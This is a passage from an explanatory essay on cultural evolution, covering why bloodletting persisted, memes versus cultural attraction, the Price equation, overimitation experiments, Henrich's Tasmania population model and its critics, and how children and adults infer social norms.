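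Cultures used bloodletting for widely different illnesses and in widely different ways, but some features recurred. Of 14 cultures with detailed descriptions, ten spoke of removing "bad blood". In 11 of the 14 where the ethnographies mention the place of the cut, healers at least sometimes cut where it hurt, such as the forehead for a headache. Europe was the only continent where they more often cut elsewhere. The Greek physician Galen, for example, treated the liver through a vein in the right hand. If other peoples had learned bloodletting from European doctors, more of them would probably have cut where Europeans did.

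The survey also raises a question for the psychological explanation. If bloodletting appeals to human minds in general, it is unclear why 45 of the 60 sampled cultures have no record of it. Ethnographers may have missed it in some of them, but probably not in all.

Miton and colleagues also ran transmission chains, experiments in which each participant learns from the previous participant's output. The participants were Americans, whose doctors no longer bleed patients as a general remedy. Stories about bloodletting survived retelling longer than stories about some other common therapies. Retelling moved the cut from a distant spot to one near the pain much more often than the reverse. In a further study, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting, which suggests how the treatment might arise without anyone inventing it.

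Some participants had probably heard of European bloodletting at school and may have filled gaps from memory. That would not easily explain the drift towards cutting at the sore spot, since Europeans usually drew blood elsewhere. A bigger limitation is that remembering a story about a treatment is much easier than undergoing it.

### Memes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection needs replicators, things copied accurately enough for the effects of selection to accumulate. Genes are one kind, and he proposed that memes, such as tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots, are another. On this view, bloodletting lasted because people readily passed the idea on, whether or not it helped the patient. The theory is attractive because it can explain why an idea spreads even when it doesn't benefit the people who hold it.

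Memetics, the research programme built on this proposal, had its own journal from 1997 to 2005 and then largely faded, partly because it explained little. Saying that an idea spread because it was a successful meme only repeats that it spread, unless someone can say in advance which ideas people will copy. Predicting that requires a psychological explanation of what people copy, and the word "meme" adds little to such an explanation.

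Researchers also could not settle what the unit of transmission was. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, discuss the example of a bowline. Two sailors can tie identical knots while following quite different mental instructions, so they share the knot but have not passed on the instructions, which are the supposed counterpart of the gene. Folktales raise the same difficulty. Listeners form a memory from several tellings and later compose a new telling from that memory, and neither is a copy of the other.

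The last objection to memes came from people sympathetic to Darwinian theories of culture, who showed that such theories don't need replicators. The meme is still a reasonable idea where copying is exact, as it is when someone shares a post by pressing a button. Acerbi and Mesoudi cite a study of Facebook posts that readers were asked to copy and paste by hand, and even then the mutation rate was only 11%.

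### Imperfect copies and attractors

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich kept selection but dropped the requirement that copying be accurate. A learner who averages over several teachers cancels out much of their individual error. If nine teachers make independent errors of similar size, their average is typically off by only a third as much. People also prefer some variants and some teachers, so a population can change in a consistent direction even though individual copying is inaccurate. On this account, bloodletting would have persisted because physicians had high standing and patients could not easily check the results.

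The anthropologist Dan Sperber rejected the view that ideas spread by copying with errors. He argued that learners rebuild what they see and hear, using what they already know. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student who takes notes in a lecture and silently corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake. If many people's corrections tend in the same direction, different versions converge on the same form, which Sperber calls an attractor. This process is called cultural attraction.

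Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, gives the example of a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the sheets eventually turn black, and from then on the machine seems to work perfectly because a copy of a black sheet is also black. In the same way, a tradition that people seem to have copied faithfully for centuries may just be one that their minds no longer alter.

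### The Price equation

George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates these two kinds of change. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to culture. Let z be some measurable feature of what a teacher does, and let w be the number of learners the teacher influences. Then

w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

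Here w̄ is the average number of learners per teacher and Δz̄ is the change in average z from teachers to learners. The selection term, cov(w, z), is positive when teachers with a high z have more learners. The last term is the transformation term, which measures how learners change what they learn. In it, Δz is the difference between a teacher's z and that of the teacher's own learners, and E takes the average over teachers.

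The two terms can have opposite effects, as in an invented example where half the healers in a region bleed patients by an elaborate procedure and half by a simple one. Healers who use the elaborate procedure impress people and attract more apprentices, but those apprentices forget many of the rules.

| | Elaborate healer | Simple healer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the healer follows | 10 | 4 |
| Number of apprentices | 3 | 1 |
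| Rules each apprentice ends up with | 6 | 4 |

The average healer follows 7 rules and has 2 apprentices. The selection term is [(3 − 2)(10 − 7) + (1 − 2)(4 − 7)] / 2 = 3. The transformation term is [3 × (−4) + 1 × 0] / 2 = −6. Their sum is −3, and dividing by w̄ = 2 gives a change of −1.5. The average falls from 7 rules to 5.5, although three-quarters of the apprentices chose an elaborate teacher. If the apprentices had forgotten nothing, the average would have risen to 8.5.

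A trend toward simpler procedures does not by itself show that people preferred healers who used simple ones. Nettle illustrates this with three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. In one, learners favoured singers with simple songs. In another, they chose singers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, they preferred complicated songs but simplified them even more strongly. Songs became more predictable in all three, along almost identical curves.

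Biologists seldom have this problem because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes. The transformation term is therefore usually close to zero, so a steady trend in a trait is good evidence of selection, but the same inference is unsafe for culture.

The equation is true by definition, so it divides up a change that has already happened and predicts nothing. Using it also requires a record of who learned from whom, and Nettle doubts that such a record is always possible, even in principle. Two friends who argue about politics for years may each change the other's mind several times, so that neither is the teacher or the learner. This matters a good deal for values, because people revise moral and political judgements through discussion all their lives, whereas they mostly learn the sounds of their native language once.

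### Drift towards what learners expect

Attraction can produce a stable tradition with no selection at all. Suppose that in each generation a share a of the learners whose teachers do not hold a variant shift towards it, and a share b of those whose teachers do hold it shift away. If x is the variant's present share, its share in the next generation is

x' = x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a

Gains equal losses when the share is x = a/(a + b), which is 0.83 for a = 0.10 and b = 0.02. The share's distance from this value is multiplied by 1 − a − b = 0.88 in each generation, so the effect of the starting share fades.

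| Generation | Starting from 0% | Starting from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% |
| 20 | 77% | 85% |
| 40 | 83% | 83% |

Even at the end, about 1.7% of learners switch in each direction every generation, and the tradition is steady only because the two flows cancel. Two societies with no contact would reach the same level if their members had the same leanings. Conformity, by contrast, can keep neighbouring villages on different customs, depending on their starting conditions.

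Claidière and colleagues generalise this into a table of each variant's effects on every variant at the next step. Their example is the word "data", which they imagine English speakers borrowing from Latin as "dar-ta". Each use of either pronunciation produces five more of the same kind. But each "dar-ta" also produces four of "day-ta", which fits English better, while each "day-ta" produces only 0.1 of "dar-ta". The population settles at 86% "day-ta", although both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well. If the variants have almost no effect on each other, the table describes ordinary selection.

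Related research on iterated learning examines what happens when each learner learns from the previous learner's output. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of learners who use Bayes' rule to combine what they expected beforehand, called the prior, with how well each possibility explains what they have seen.

Imagine apprentices who must work out whether their teacher's rule is to cut where it hurts or to cut elsewhere. Before seeing anything, they give the first rule a probability of 0.8. Teachers follow their own rule 90% of the time. An apprentice who watches one cut at the sore spot raises the probability of the first rule to

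(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97

An apprentice who watches one cut elsewhere lowers it to 0.31. Each apprentice then adopts a rule at random with those probabilities and goes on to teach. The apprentice of a teacher whose rule is to cut elsewhere adopts the rule of cutting at the sore spot with probability 0.374, and the reverse change has probability 0.094. These are the a and b of the attraction model, and 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) = 0.80, which is the prior. The evidence passed along the chain affects how fast the chain reaches this value, but not the value itself.

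The same thing happens for any set of possible rules. If the teachers' rules are already distributed according to the prior, learners see each piece of evidence d exactly as often as they would have expected. Averaging their conclusions over that evidence gives back the prior:

Σ P(rule | d) × P(d) = P(rule)

The result depends on learners adopting rules in proportion to their probability. If they always adopt the more likely rule, the chain in the example settles at 50%, because each apprentice follows the one cut they saw. With a prior of 0.95, the same learners settle at 100%, because one observation can't overturn so strong an expectation. So we can't always infer exactly what a chain's members expected from where the chain ends up.

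Experiments do show a drift towards shared forms. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe one in which the first participant learned made-up words paired at random with shades of colour, and each later participant learned from the previous participant's answers. Over 13 generations, the words gradually came to cover ranges of colour like those of real colour terms. In other experiments of this kind, artificial languages became compositional, meaning that speakers could build new expressions out of meaningful parts.

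In linear transmission chains, including the chains of bloodletting stories, each participant has exactly one successor, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero by design. The bloodletting chains show that transformation can have a large effect without selection, but not how large its effect is when people can choose whom to learn from.

### What the two camps disagree about

In 2002 Henrich and Boyd published a model in which selection always overrides attraction. In their example, beliefs about the moon range from seeing it as a being with intentions to seeing it as a lump of rock, and learners who hear a mixture drift towards the nearer extreme. If people are even slightly more likely to learn from those who hold the rock view, the whole population eventually adopts it, however strong the pull of the other extreme. Strong attraction leaves no one with intermediate beliefs,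 so selection determines which of the two remaining variants spreads.

Claidière and Sperber replied in 2007 that the result holds only if the belief people favour is itself an attractor and nobody ever escapes an attractor's pull. If people most admire a mixed view, the population ends up at whichever extreme is nearer to that view. If learners sometimes jump from one extreme to the other, both attraction and selection affect the outcome. Both also affect it when selection is added to the simple model above. If learners are 5% more likely to pick a teacher who holds the other variant, the first variant settles at 77% instead of 83%, and if they are 50% more likely, it settles at 28%. Which force matters more depends on their sizes, which have to be measured.

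Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that much of the remaining dispute is about words. Claidière and colleagues count selection as a special case of attraction, so for them attraction means any directional change in culture, which cultural evolution already covers. If attraction means only that learners reshape ideas, then Boyd and Richerson described it in their 1985 book as guided variation, in which people modify a practice through their own learning and pass on the modified version.

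Whether a change counts as selection or reshaping can also depend on the unit of analysis. If someone hears three stories and retells two of them word for word, each story was either copied or dropped, which looks like selection, but the set of stories as a whole has changed, which looks like reshaping. With bloodletting, learners may have passed on the general idea of drawing blood to heal intact while they kept changing where to cut.

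Morin concedes much of this. He had shown that sitters in European portraits increasingly looked straight at the viewer over time, and he accepts that his data cannot show whether painters copied the most successful portraits or each altered the style they had learned. But he resists equating attraction with guided variation, because guided variation separates individual learning, which creates change, from copying, which preserves what is copied. Medieval scribes did both at once. Many of their errors began as attempts to correct the text, and the same knowledge that led them to make these errors often helped them restore the right reading.

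That claim can be tested. If he is right, the same people should pass on some versions almost intact and distort others in a predictable direction, much as participants in the bloodletting chains mostly kept stories about cutting at the sore spot and altered the rest. How faithfully people copy also varies with the subject. Parents choose from existing first names and rarely alter them, while storytellers change a tale each time they tell it. A Windsor knot fails if even one of its ten steps is wrong, so people have little room to reconstruct it.

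Few experiments have measured both forces. Acerbi and Mesoudi single out one by Eriksson and Coultas on urban legends, in which disgusting material did better both when participants retold the stories and when they chose which ones to pass on. Bland material vanished by the end only in the chains where people chose, which suggests that selection was the stronger force in this experiment.

Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, tested what happens when an appealing idea is also a poor one. They asked 480 people to feed nine on-screen plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 points. Nutrient colour did not affect the harvest, so the best plan was to give each plant one blue nutrient. Participants worked in chains of four generations, with three people in each generation. From the second generation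 on, they saw the scores and advice of three predecessors and chose one to learn from.

When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants had colours, the rise was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The most common solution was to match the colours of the nutrients to the plants, for example by mixing red and blue for a purple flower, at about five times the cost of the best plan. Participants in the coloured version picked the highest scorer 78% of the time, so they were selecting by results. But they had less variety to select from, because only 52% of the solutions they tried were unique, compared with 78% in the grey version.

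The feedback was also noisy. Matching colours scored 80 points less than the best plan, but chance typically moved the score of a fully fed field by about 100 points either way. Bloodletters got even less informative feedback, because many patients with a fever recover with or without treatment.

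## Puzzle boxes, lost tools and the build-up of know-how

A bloodletter's apprentice could not tell which parts of the procedure mattered, if any did. People learning useful crafts often have the same difficulty, so they may find it safest to copy every step, like the learner who copies all of a good hunter's habits. To find out how far people take this copying, psychologists have shown children and apes procedures in which some steps plainly do nothing.

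### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. They used a 20-centimetre box with one hole in the top, behind a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. A demonstrator hit the bolt, pushed it aside and put a rod into the top hole. These steps did not help to get the reward, because a barrier blocked the rod. She then opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children.

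One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent, so an observer could see the rod hit the barrier. Each participant had three tries with each version, and half of them started with the opaque one. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
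| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless steps, but mostly dropped them once they could see inside. Those that began with the transparent box went on ignoring the top hole when the box became opaque. The children used the top hole with both boxes. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main study she therefore told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room during each try.

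The samples were small. Poking sticks into holes also comes naturally to chimpanzees, so the animals with the opaque box may have learned only where to poke. That would weaken the claim that they imitated the demonstrator, but it wouldn't affect the contrast with the children.

### Why people copy useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour overimitation, which means copying steps that plainly do nothing towards the goal. They suspected that children do it because they misunderstand how the object works, and tried hard to make the children stop.

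Researchers first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An adult would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then praise the children for saying that the feather was silly. The adult next opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object with a mixture of useful and useless steps, and left the room. The children performed the useless steps far more often than other children who had seen no demonstration. Those who had done best in training copied just as much as the rest.

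Next the experimenter told each child that the study was over. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked the child to check whether an assistant had put the toys back. On two of the three objects, the children still copied the useless steps about as often as before. In another experiment, he warned 29 children that he might do something silly and told them to do only what was necessary. The warning made no detectable difference.

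Lyons and his colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works. The children didn't copy every movement. Some had watched the adult turn a wire cage by an awkward handle, and 78% of those who copied this useless turn found an easier grip.

A mistaken belief about causes explains why the warning failed, but it explains copying by older children and adults less well. Adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, although adults presumably understand the boxes better. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box in a public area of Edinburgh Zoo, where a confederate posing as a visitor opened it. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every useless step, without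 knowing that they were in an experiment. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects that were easy to understand. The children still overimitated a good deal, and the older ones did so more.

Another explanation is affiliation, in which people copy to share an activity with someone or to be liked. This fits Marsh and colleagues' finding that older children copied a live demonstrator more than one on video, but it fits less well with their finding that these children copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, showed 89 preschoolers a scene in which one person did something wrong and another helped. The children then copied useless steps from the wrongdoer as readily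 as from the helper. They favoured the helper only after learning that there was more than one way to do the task. This suggests that children copy adults by default, and that liking matters only when they see a choice.

The remaining explanation is that people are learning a rule. They take the useless step to be part of how the task is done, as with clinking glasses before drinking. According to Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), the imitator therefore expects everyone to perform the step and regards leaving it out as a mistake. Rule-learning explains why adults overimitate and why children correct others who skip a step. The other explanations can also be partly true, since a child can believe that a step is necessary, want to please the adult and think it the proper way to behave.

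Overimitation is common across cultures but varies in strength. In 2010 Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli found that Bushman children in the Kalahari copied useless steps much as children in Brisbane did. In 2015 Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found far less overimitation among children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, although Aka adults overimitated readily. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys overimitated more than girls across the cultures studied. The Aka result would be hard to explain if overimitation were purely an automatic part of early learning.

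The University of Oxford's *Why do magic and ritual survive for centuries?*, a news release of October 2026, describes an experiment by Robert Jagiello and Harvey Whitehouse on how belonging affects copying. They had 176 British adults play an online ball-tossing game in which the other players, all computer-controlled, stopped passing to half of them. Everyone then watched short sequences of hand movements with a stick and cups, and filmed themselves copying them. Some participants heard that the movements were a way of filtering water, and some that they were an expert technique to be explained later. Others heard that the movements cleaned water by magic from a distance, or that they were a medieval greeting with no practical purpose.

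Participants whom the other players had ignored copied the magical and greeting versions more accurately than included participants did. Exclusion did not affect how accurately participants copied the two practical versions. The researchers had not expected such a large effect for magic, because the magical version, like the filtering technique, had a stated goal. They argue that people can treat the same action either as a means to a result or as a way of showing that they belong, and that feeling left out makes them more careful about the second. Watson-Jones, Legare and colleagues (2014), in *Task-specific effects of ostracism on imitative fidelity in early childhood*, had also found that the effect of ostracism depended on the task, in a study of 96 children aged three to six.

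The Oxford versions differed in small visual details, such as whether the cups held water, as well as in their descriptions, so the descriptions may not account for the whole difference. The excluded participants also varied less from one another when copying the magical and greeting versions, which would help a ritual stay the same over generations. But that analysis was exploratory, and nobody in the study learned from another participant.

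### The ratchet

Cumulative culture is know-how that people have improved over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared its build-up to a ratchet, a wheel that can turn forwards but not back, because faithful copying keeps earlier improvements from being lost.

Hunters in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. If learners get each step right 90% of the time, only 23% of them get the whole sequence right, since 0.9^14 ≈ 0.23. If they get each step right 99% of the time, 87% do. A useful fifteenth step helps later generations only if they also learn the other fourteen.

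Copying a useless step wastes a little time, but leaving out a necessary one can ruin the result, and the harm may go unnoticed. Bitter cassava, a root crop of the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide, which people there remove through a long process of grating, washing and waiting. Boiling the root takes away the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook could easily conclude that the other steps are unnecessary, but years of eating badly processed cassava can still cause chronic poisoning.

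Accurate copying only preserves what people already know. For skills to improve, some learners must do better than their teachers, and others must then choose to copy those learners. How often this happens depends partly on how many learners there are.

### Tasmania and the number of learners

People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs, nets, fish-hooks or bone tools, and wore wallaby skins over their shoulders instead of fitted cloaks.

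The clearest evidence that the Tasmanians lost technology is the decline of their bone tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one about 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappear, about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later reported that the islanders refused offers of fish with disgust.

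Henrich assumed that the Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else and looked for the cause in the number of people learning from one another. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, and most fall short. The average skill then changes by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δz̄ is the change in average skill over one generation.
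- α is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the teacher.
- β measures how widely learners' results vary.
- N is the number of learners who can draw on the same pool of teachers.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

Henrich draws the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. The most common result is α below the teacher's and the average is εβ above that, so the average learner ends up α − εβ below the teacher. The teacher was the best of N people in the previous generation, and the best of N is on average β ln N above that generation's average. Subtracting α − εβ from β ln N gives the formula.

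Variation between learners therefore helps, since a lucky error can produce the next generation's best teacher. A larger N helps because it makes such luck more likely. Skill holds steady when Δz̄ is zero, which happens at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

If α = 7 and β = 1, then N* = e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With fewer learners, the skill decays. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 active learners for any one skill. He started from 4,000 inhabitants, left out children and the old, and allowed for the division of work between men and women. The table compares 800 learners with 4,000, keeping β = 1.

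| α | Learners needed (N*) | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

The same fall in population can let an easy skill keep improving slowly while a harder one decays. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. The online textbook chapter *Demography* simulates the model and gets population thresholds of 639 and 4,806 for α = 7 and α = 9, close to the formula's values. Nobody had measured α or β for any real craft when Henrich wrote, so the thresholds illustrate the model and are not estimates for Tasmania.

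Some archaeologists had argued that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these weren't worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich replied by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and had similar animals. People there fished with lines, spears and nets, sewed skin capes and leggings, and hunted with bows. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

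### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its use for Tasmania. They note that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Under the model, the hardest skills should disappear first, yet later Tasmanians wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and made necklaces of pierced shells, all of which were probably harder.

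A partial defence is that the skill in decline may have been tailoring, since Henrich cites evidence that people used some of the bone tools to make clothing. But the clothing has not survived, so researchers can only infer that people stopped making it. The two sides also describe the same boats differently. Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to tow by swimming, while Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the more difficult things the Tasmanians made.

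The evidence about fish is uncertain too. The archaeologist Emma Bassett has argued that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there. Henrich answers that seal bones keep appearing after the fish bones stop. He adds that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished. In that case, though, fishing would not be an example of a skill that decayed.

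Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that learners copy the best person available. In simulations where children learn only from a parent, or follow the majority, population size has no effect on skill. Studies of small societies often find that children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had already considered learners who copy the best person a share p of the time and a parent otherwise, and found that this slows the change in average skill without moving the threshold. His formula for that case gives zero change when p is zero, so he assumes that children who learn from a parent lose no skill on average, which is generous for a difficult craft.

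Comparisons between living or recent societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside some other cause, such as how risky the environment was. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one among 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other among 45 small food-producing societies. The other six found no such link. But population size (N) in Henrich's model includes everyone from whom a person might learn, so a small group that often meets its neighbours may have a large N. A study that counts only a group's own members could therefore miss an effect of population size.

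Experiments let researchers control the number of learners. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had volunteers in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 play a computer game in which they made simple arrowheads and more complicated fishing nets. Larger groups lost less know-how, improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both skills. But players could see others' scores and study what they had done, which made it easy to copy the best. The experiment supports Henrich's reasoning for people who learn this way, but it can't show that the Tasmanians did.

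### What animals can build up

Many researchers long thought that only humans had cumulative culture, partly because chimpanzees seemed to copy too loosely to preserve improvements. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes a study in which Tomasello's team compared 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, and the children did better than the apes only at social learning. But chimpanzees can copy accurately when the task suits them. Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006), in *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains*, found that foraging techniques passed intact along chains of both chimpanzees and children.

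Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others skills they fail to invent on their own. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push one tab aside before a second would move and uncover sugar. No bee solved it alone in up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily rewarding them for the first step, and a third of the bees that foraged with these demonstrators learned both steps without that extra reward.

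Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia a machine that released peanuts if an animal picked up a ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and closed the drawer. In three months none of them worked it out. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to use the machine.

These results refute the claim that only humans can learn skills from others that they would not invent alone. They don't show that animals build up such skills over generations, because people designed the tasks and trained the first demonstrators. Evidence for accumulation has to come from animals' own traditions. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) cites humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time.

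Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal cultures can accumulate changes and that some animals pass on behaviour faithfully. They also compare culture with epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on chemical marks that affect how genes work without changing the DNA sequence. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission can explain why humans dominate so many environments. They argue instead that human culture is open-ended, meaning it can keep expanding into new kinds of behaviour. Animal cultures affect a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures also cover clothing, table manners, storytelling and much else.

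Morgan suggests that animals may find it hard to plan long sequences with smaller goals nested inside larger ones, as a person does when cooking a meal. If so, an animal tradition could improve for a while and then stop at the longest sequence its members can manage. This is harder to test than the older claim that only humans accumulate culture, which a single animal tradition that grows more complex would refute. No set of observations can prove that human culture has no limit.

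## Children, puppets and the internalization of rules

Doing a technique badly, such as tying on an arrowhead poorly, leads to a poor result, while breaking a norm, such as eating with the wrong hand, may anger other people. People who learn a norm must therefore learn a way of acting and also come to see it as the right way, for themselves and for others. The rule-learning explanation of overimitation depends on children doing this readily, but copying alone can't confirm that they do, since a child may repeat an action only because they haven't seen any other. Psychologists have found better evidence in how children react when someone else breaks a rule.

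### The daxing game

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught German children games with made-up names. In one, called daxing, an adult joined two pieces of wood into a bat and pushed a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid in by itself, and treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a hand puppet named Max said he was going to dax, then tilted the board.

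In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as things one could do and named neither, and Max said only that he would show the child something. He then performed the same action as in the other condition, but here it was not a mistake.

The 24 three-year-olds often corrected Max when he got the game wrong, with remarks such as "It does not go like this!", and rarely did so in the control condition. The 24 two-year-olds also objected more when Max had made a mistake, but they mostly gave orders such as "Take the stick!" and seldom used words about right and wrong.

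In a follow-up, every child learned the game before Max did something ordinary with the pieces, such as building with the blocks. He first said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. The younger children were given simpler games, but both age groups objected mainly when he had said he would dax. They applied the rule to anyone playing the game, not to all uses of the blocks.

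### Other reasons to object to a puppet

Some critics doubt that games are a good way to study how children learn social norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess but hasn't wronged anyone.

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Young children's protest* that a child might correct Max without thinking he had broken a norm. The child might object because Max was disobeying an adult, or might try to help because he seemed clumsy, especially as the children had practised correcting his blunders in a warm-up. The child might also react to Max saying one thing and doing another, which happened only when he broke the rule, in the follow-up as well.

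To test the last possibility, they acted out stories with toy figures at a pedestrian crossing for 37 children aged three to five, nearly all of whom knew the traffic-light rule. Five of the children said something when a toy child crossed at a red light, while 15 did when a toy child said she would cross the road and then crossed a yard instead, which broke no rule. The story format does not explain their silence about the red light, because 15 of 32 children used words about right and wrong when the team acted out the daxing game in the same way.

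These results weaken the case that children are defending a norm whenever they protest, but they don't explain all the protests. Brandl and colleagues' survey of the research includes a 2012 study in which three-year-olds corrected mistakes in a game only when a member of their own group made them, although they objected equally to harm done by insiders and outsiders. A child who was merely puzzled by inconsistency would have no reason to care who was being inconsistent. Deference to adults doesn't seem to explain everything either. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party and then heard someone else endorse different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker, whether an adult or another child, described a custom rather than a personal preference, though only 28% followed the custom.

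### Rules from a single action

In 2016 Marco Schmidt and his colleagues ran an experiment without the name, the teacher or the obvious mistake that had been part of the daxing study. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, they reported that three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. The children did the same when they got the chance, and they protested when someone else used the objects differently. They didn't treat the action as a rule if the stranger had marked it as an accident.

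Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, suggest that young children assume deliberate actions follow a rule unless something indicates otherwise. This would help them learn many customs quickly, but also lead them to infer some that don't exist. *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* reports that three-year-olds protested whether or not an adult had deliberately taught them how to use an object, but kept correcting newcomers for longer if the adult had.

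### How advice becomes a prohibition

Adults, too, can infer a rule that nobody stated, and over several retellings this can turn advice into a ban. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) showed this in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, using transmission chains of American adults. The first participants read that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks, creatures that live on an island. Each participant imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child. Participants in the next generation read one of these messages instead of the original text, then wrote their own, and so on for four generations.

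Everyone also rated, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that eating the berries was forbidden, that Glerks were punished for it, and so on. The original text mentioned no rule. Other chains began with different dangers, such as trees with weak branches or caves with tigers.

The researchers attribute the change to two habits. Teachers like to be brief, and they leave out the reason because "Don't eat the purple berries" is all a child needs to know. Learners, in turn, tend to hear an order given without a reason as a rule. Someone who never heard the reason can't pass it on, so even a mild preference for brevity adds up. If 30% of those who know the reason leave it out at each retelling, 24% of messages still contain it after four retellings, and fewer than 3% after ten.

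Across the five stories, average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The scale's midpoint is 3.5, so people at the end of the chains leaned towards seeing a punishable offence but were far from certain.

In another set of chains, the berries were merely "icky". People who received only an order agreed more strongly that the berries were forbidden, by 1.25 points, than those who were also given a reason. By the fourth generation, many participants also thought the berries were dangerous. In a further set, the berries were unsafe only for a neighbouring group, the Hibbles. The share of messages that simply told Glerk children not to eat them rose from 9% in the first generation to 44% in the fourth.

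One set of transmission chains began with the ban "Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries." The ban mostly survived, but the share of messages that were orders without a reason fell from 91% to 63%, because some participants added their own reason, usually that the berries were unsafe. The reason a community gives for a rule may therefore have been added after the rule was already in place.

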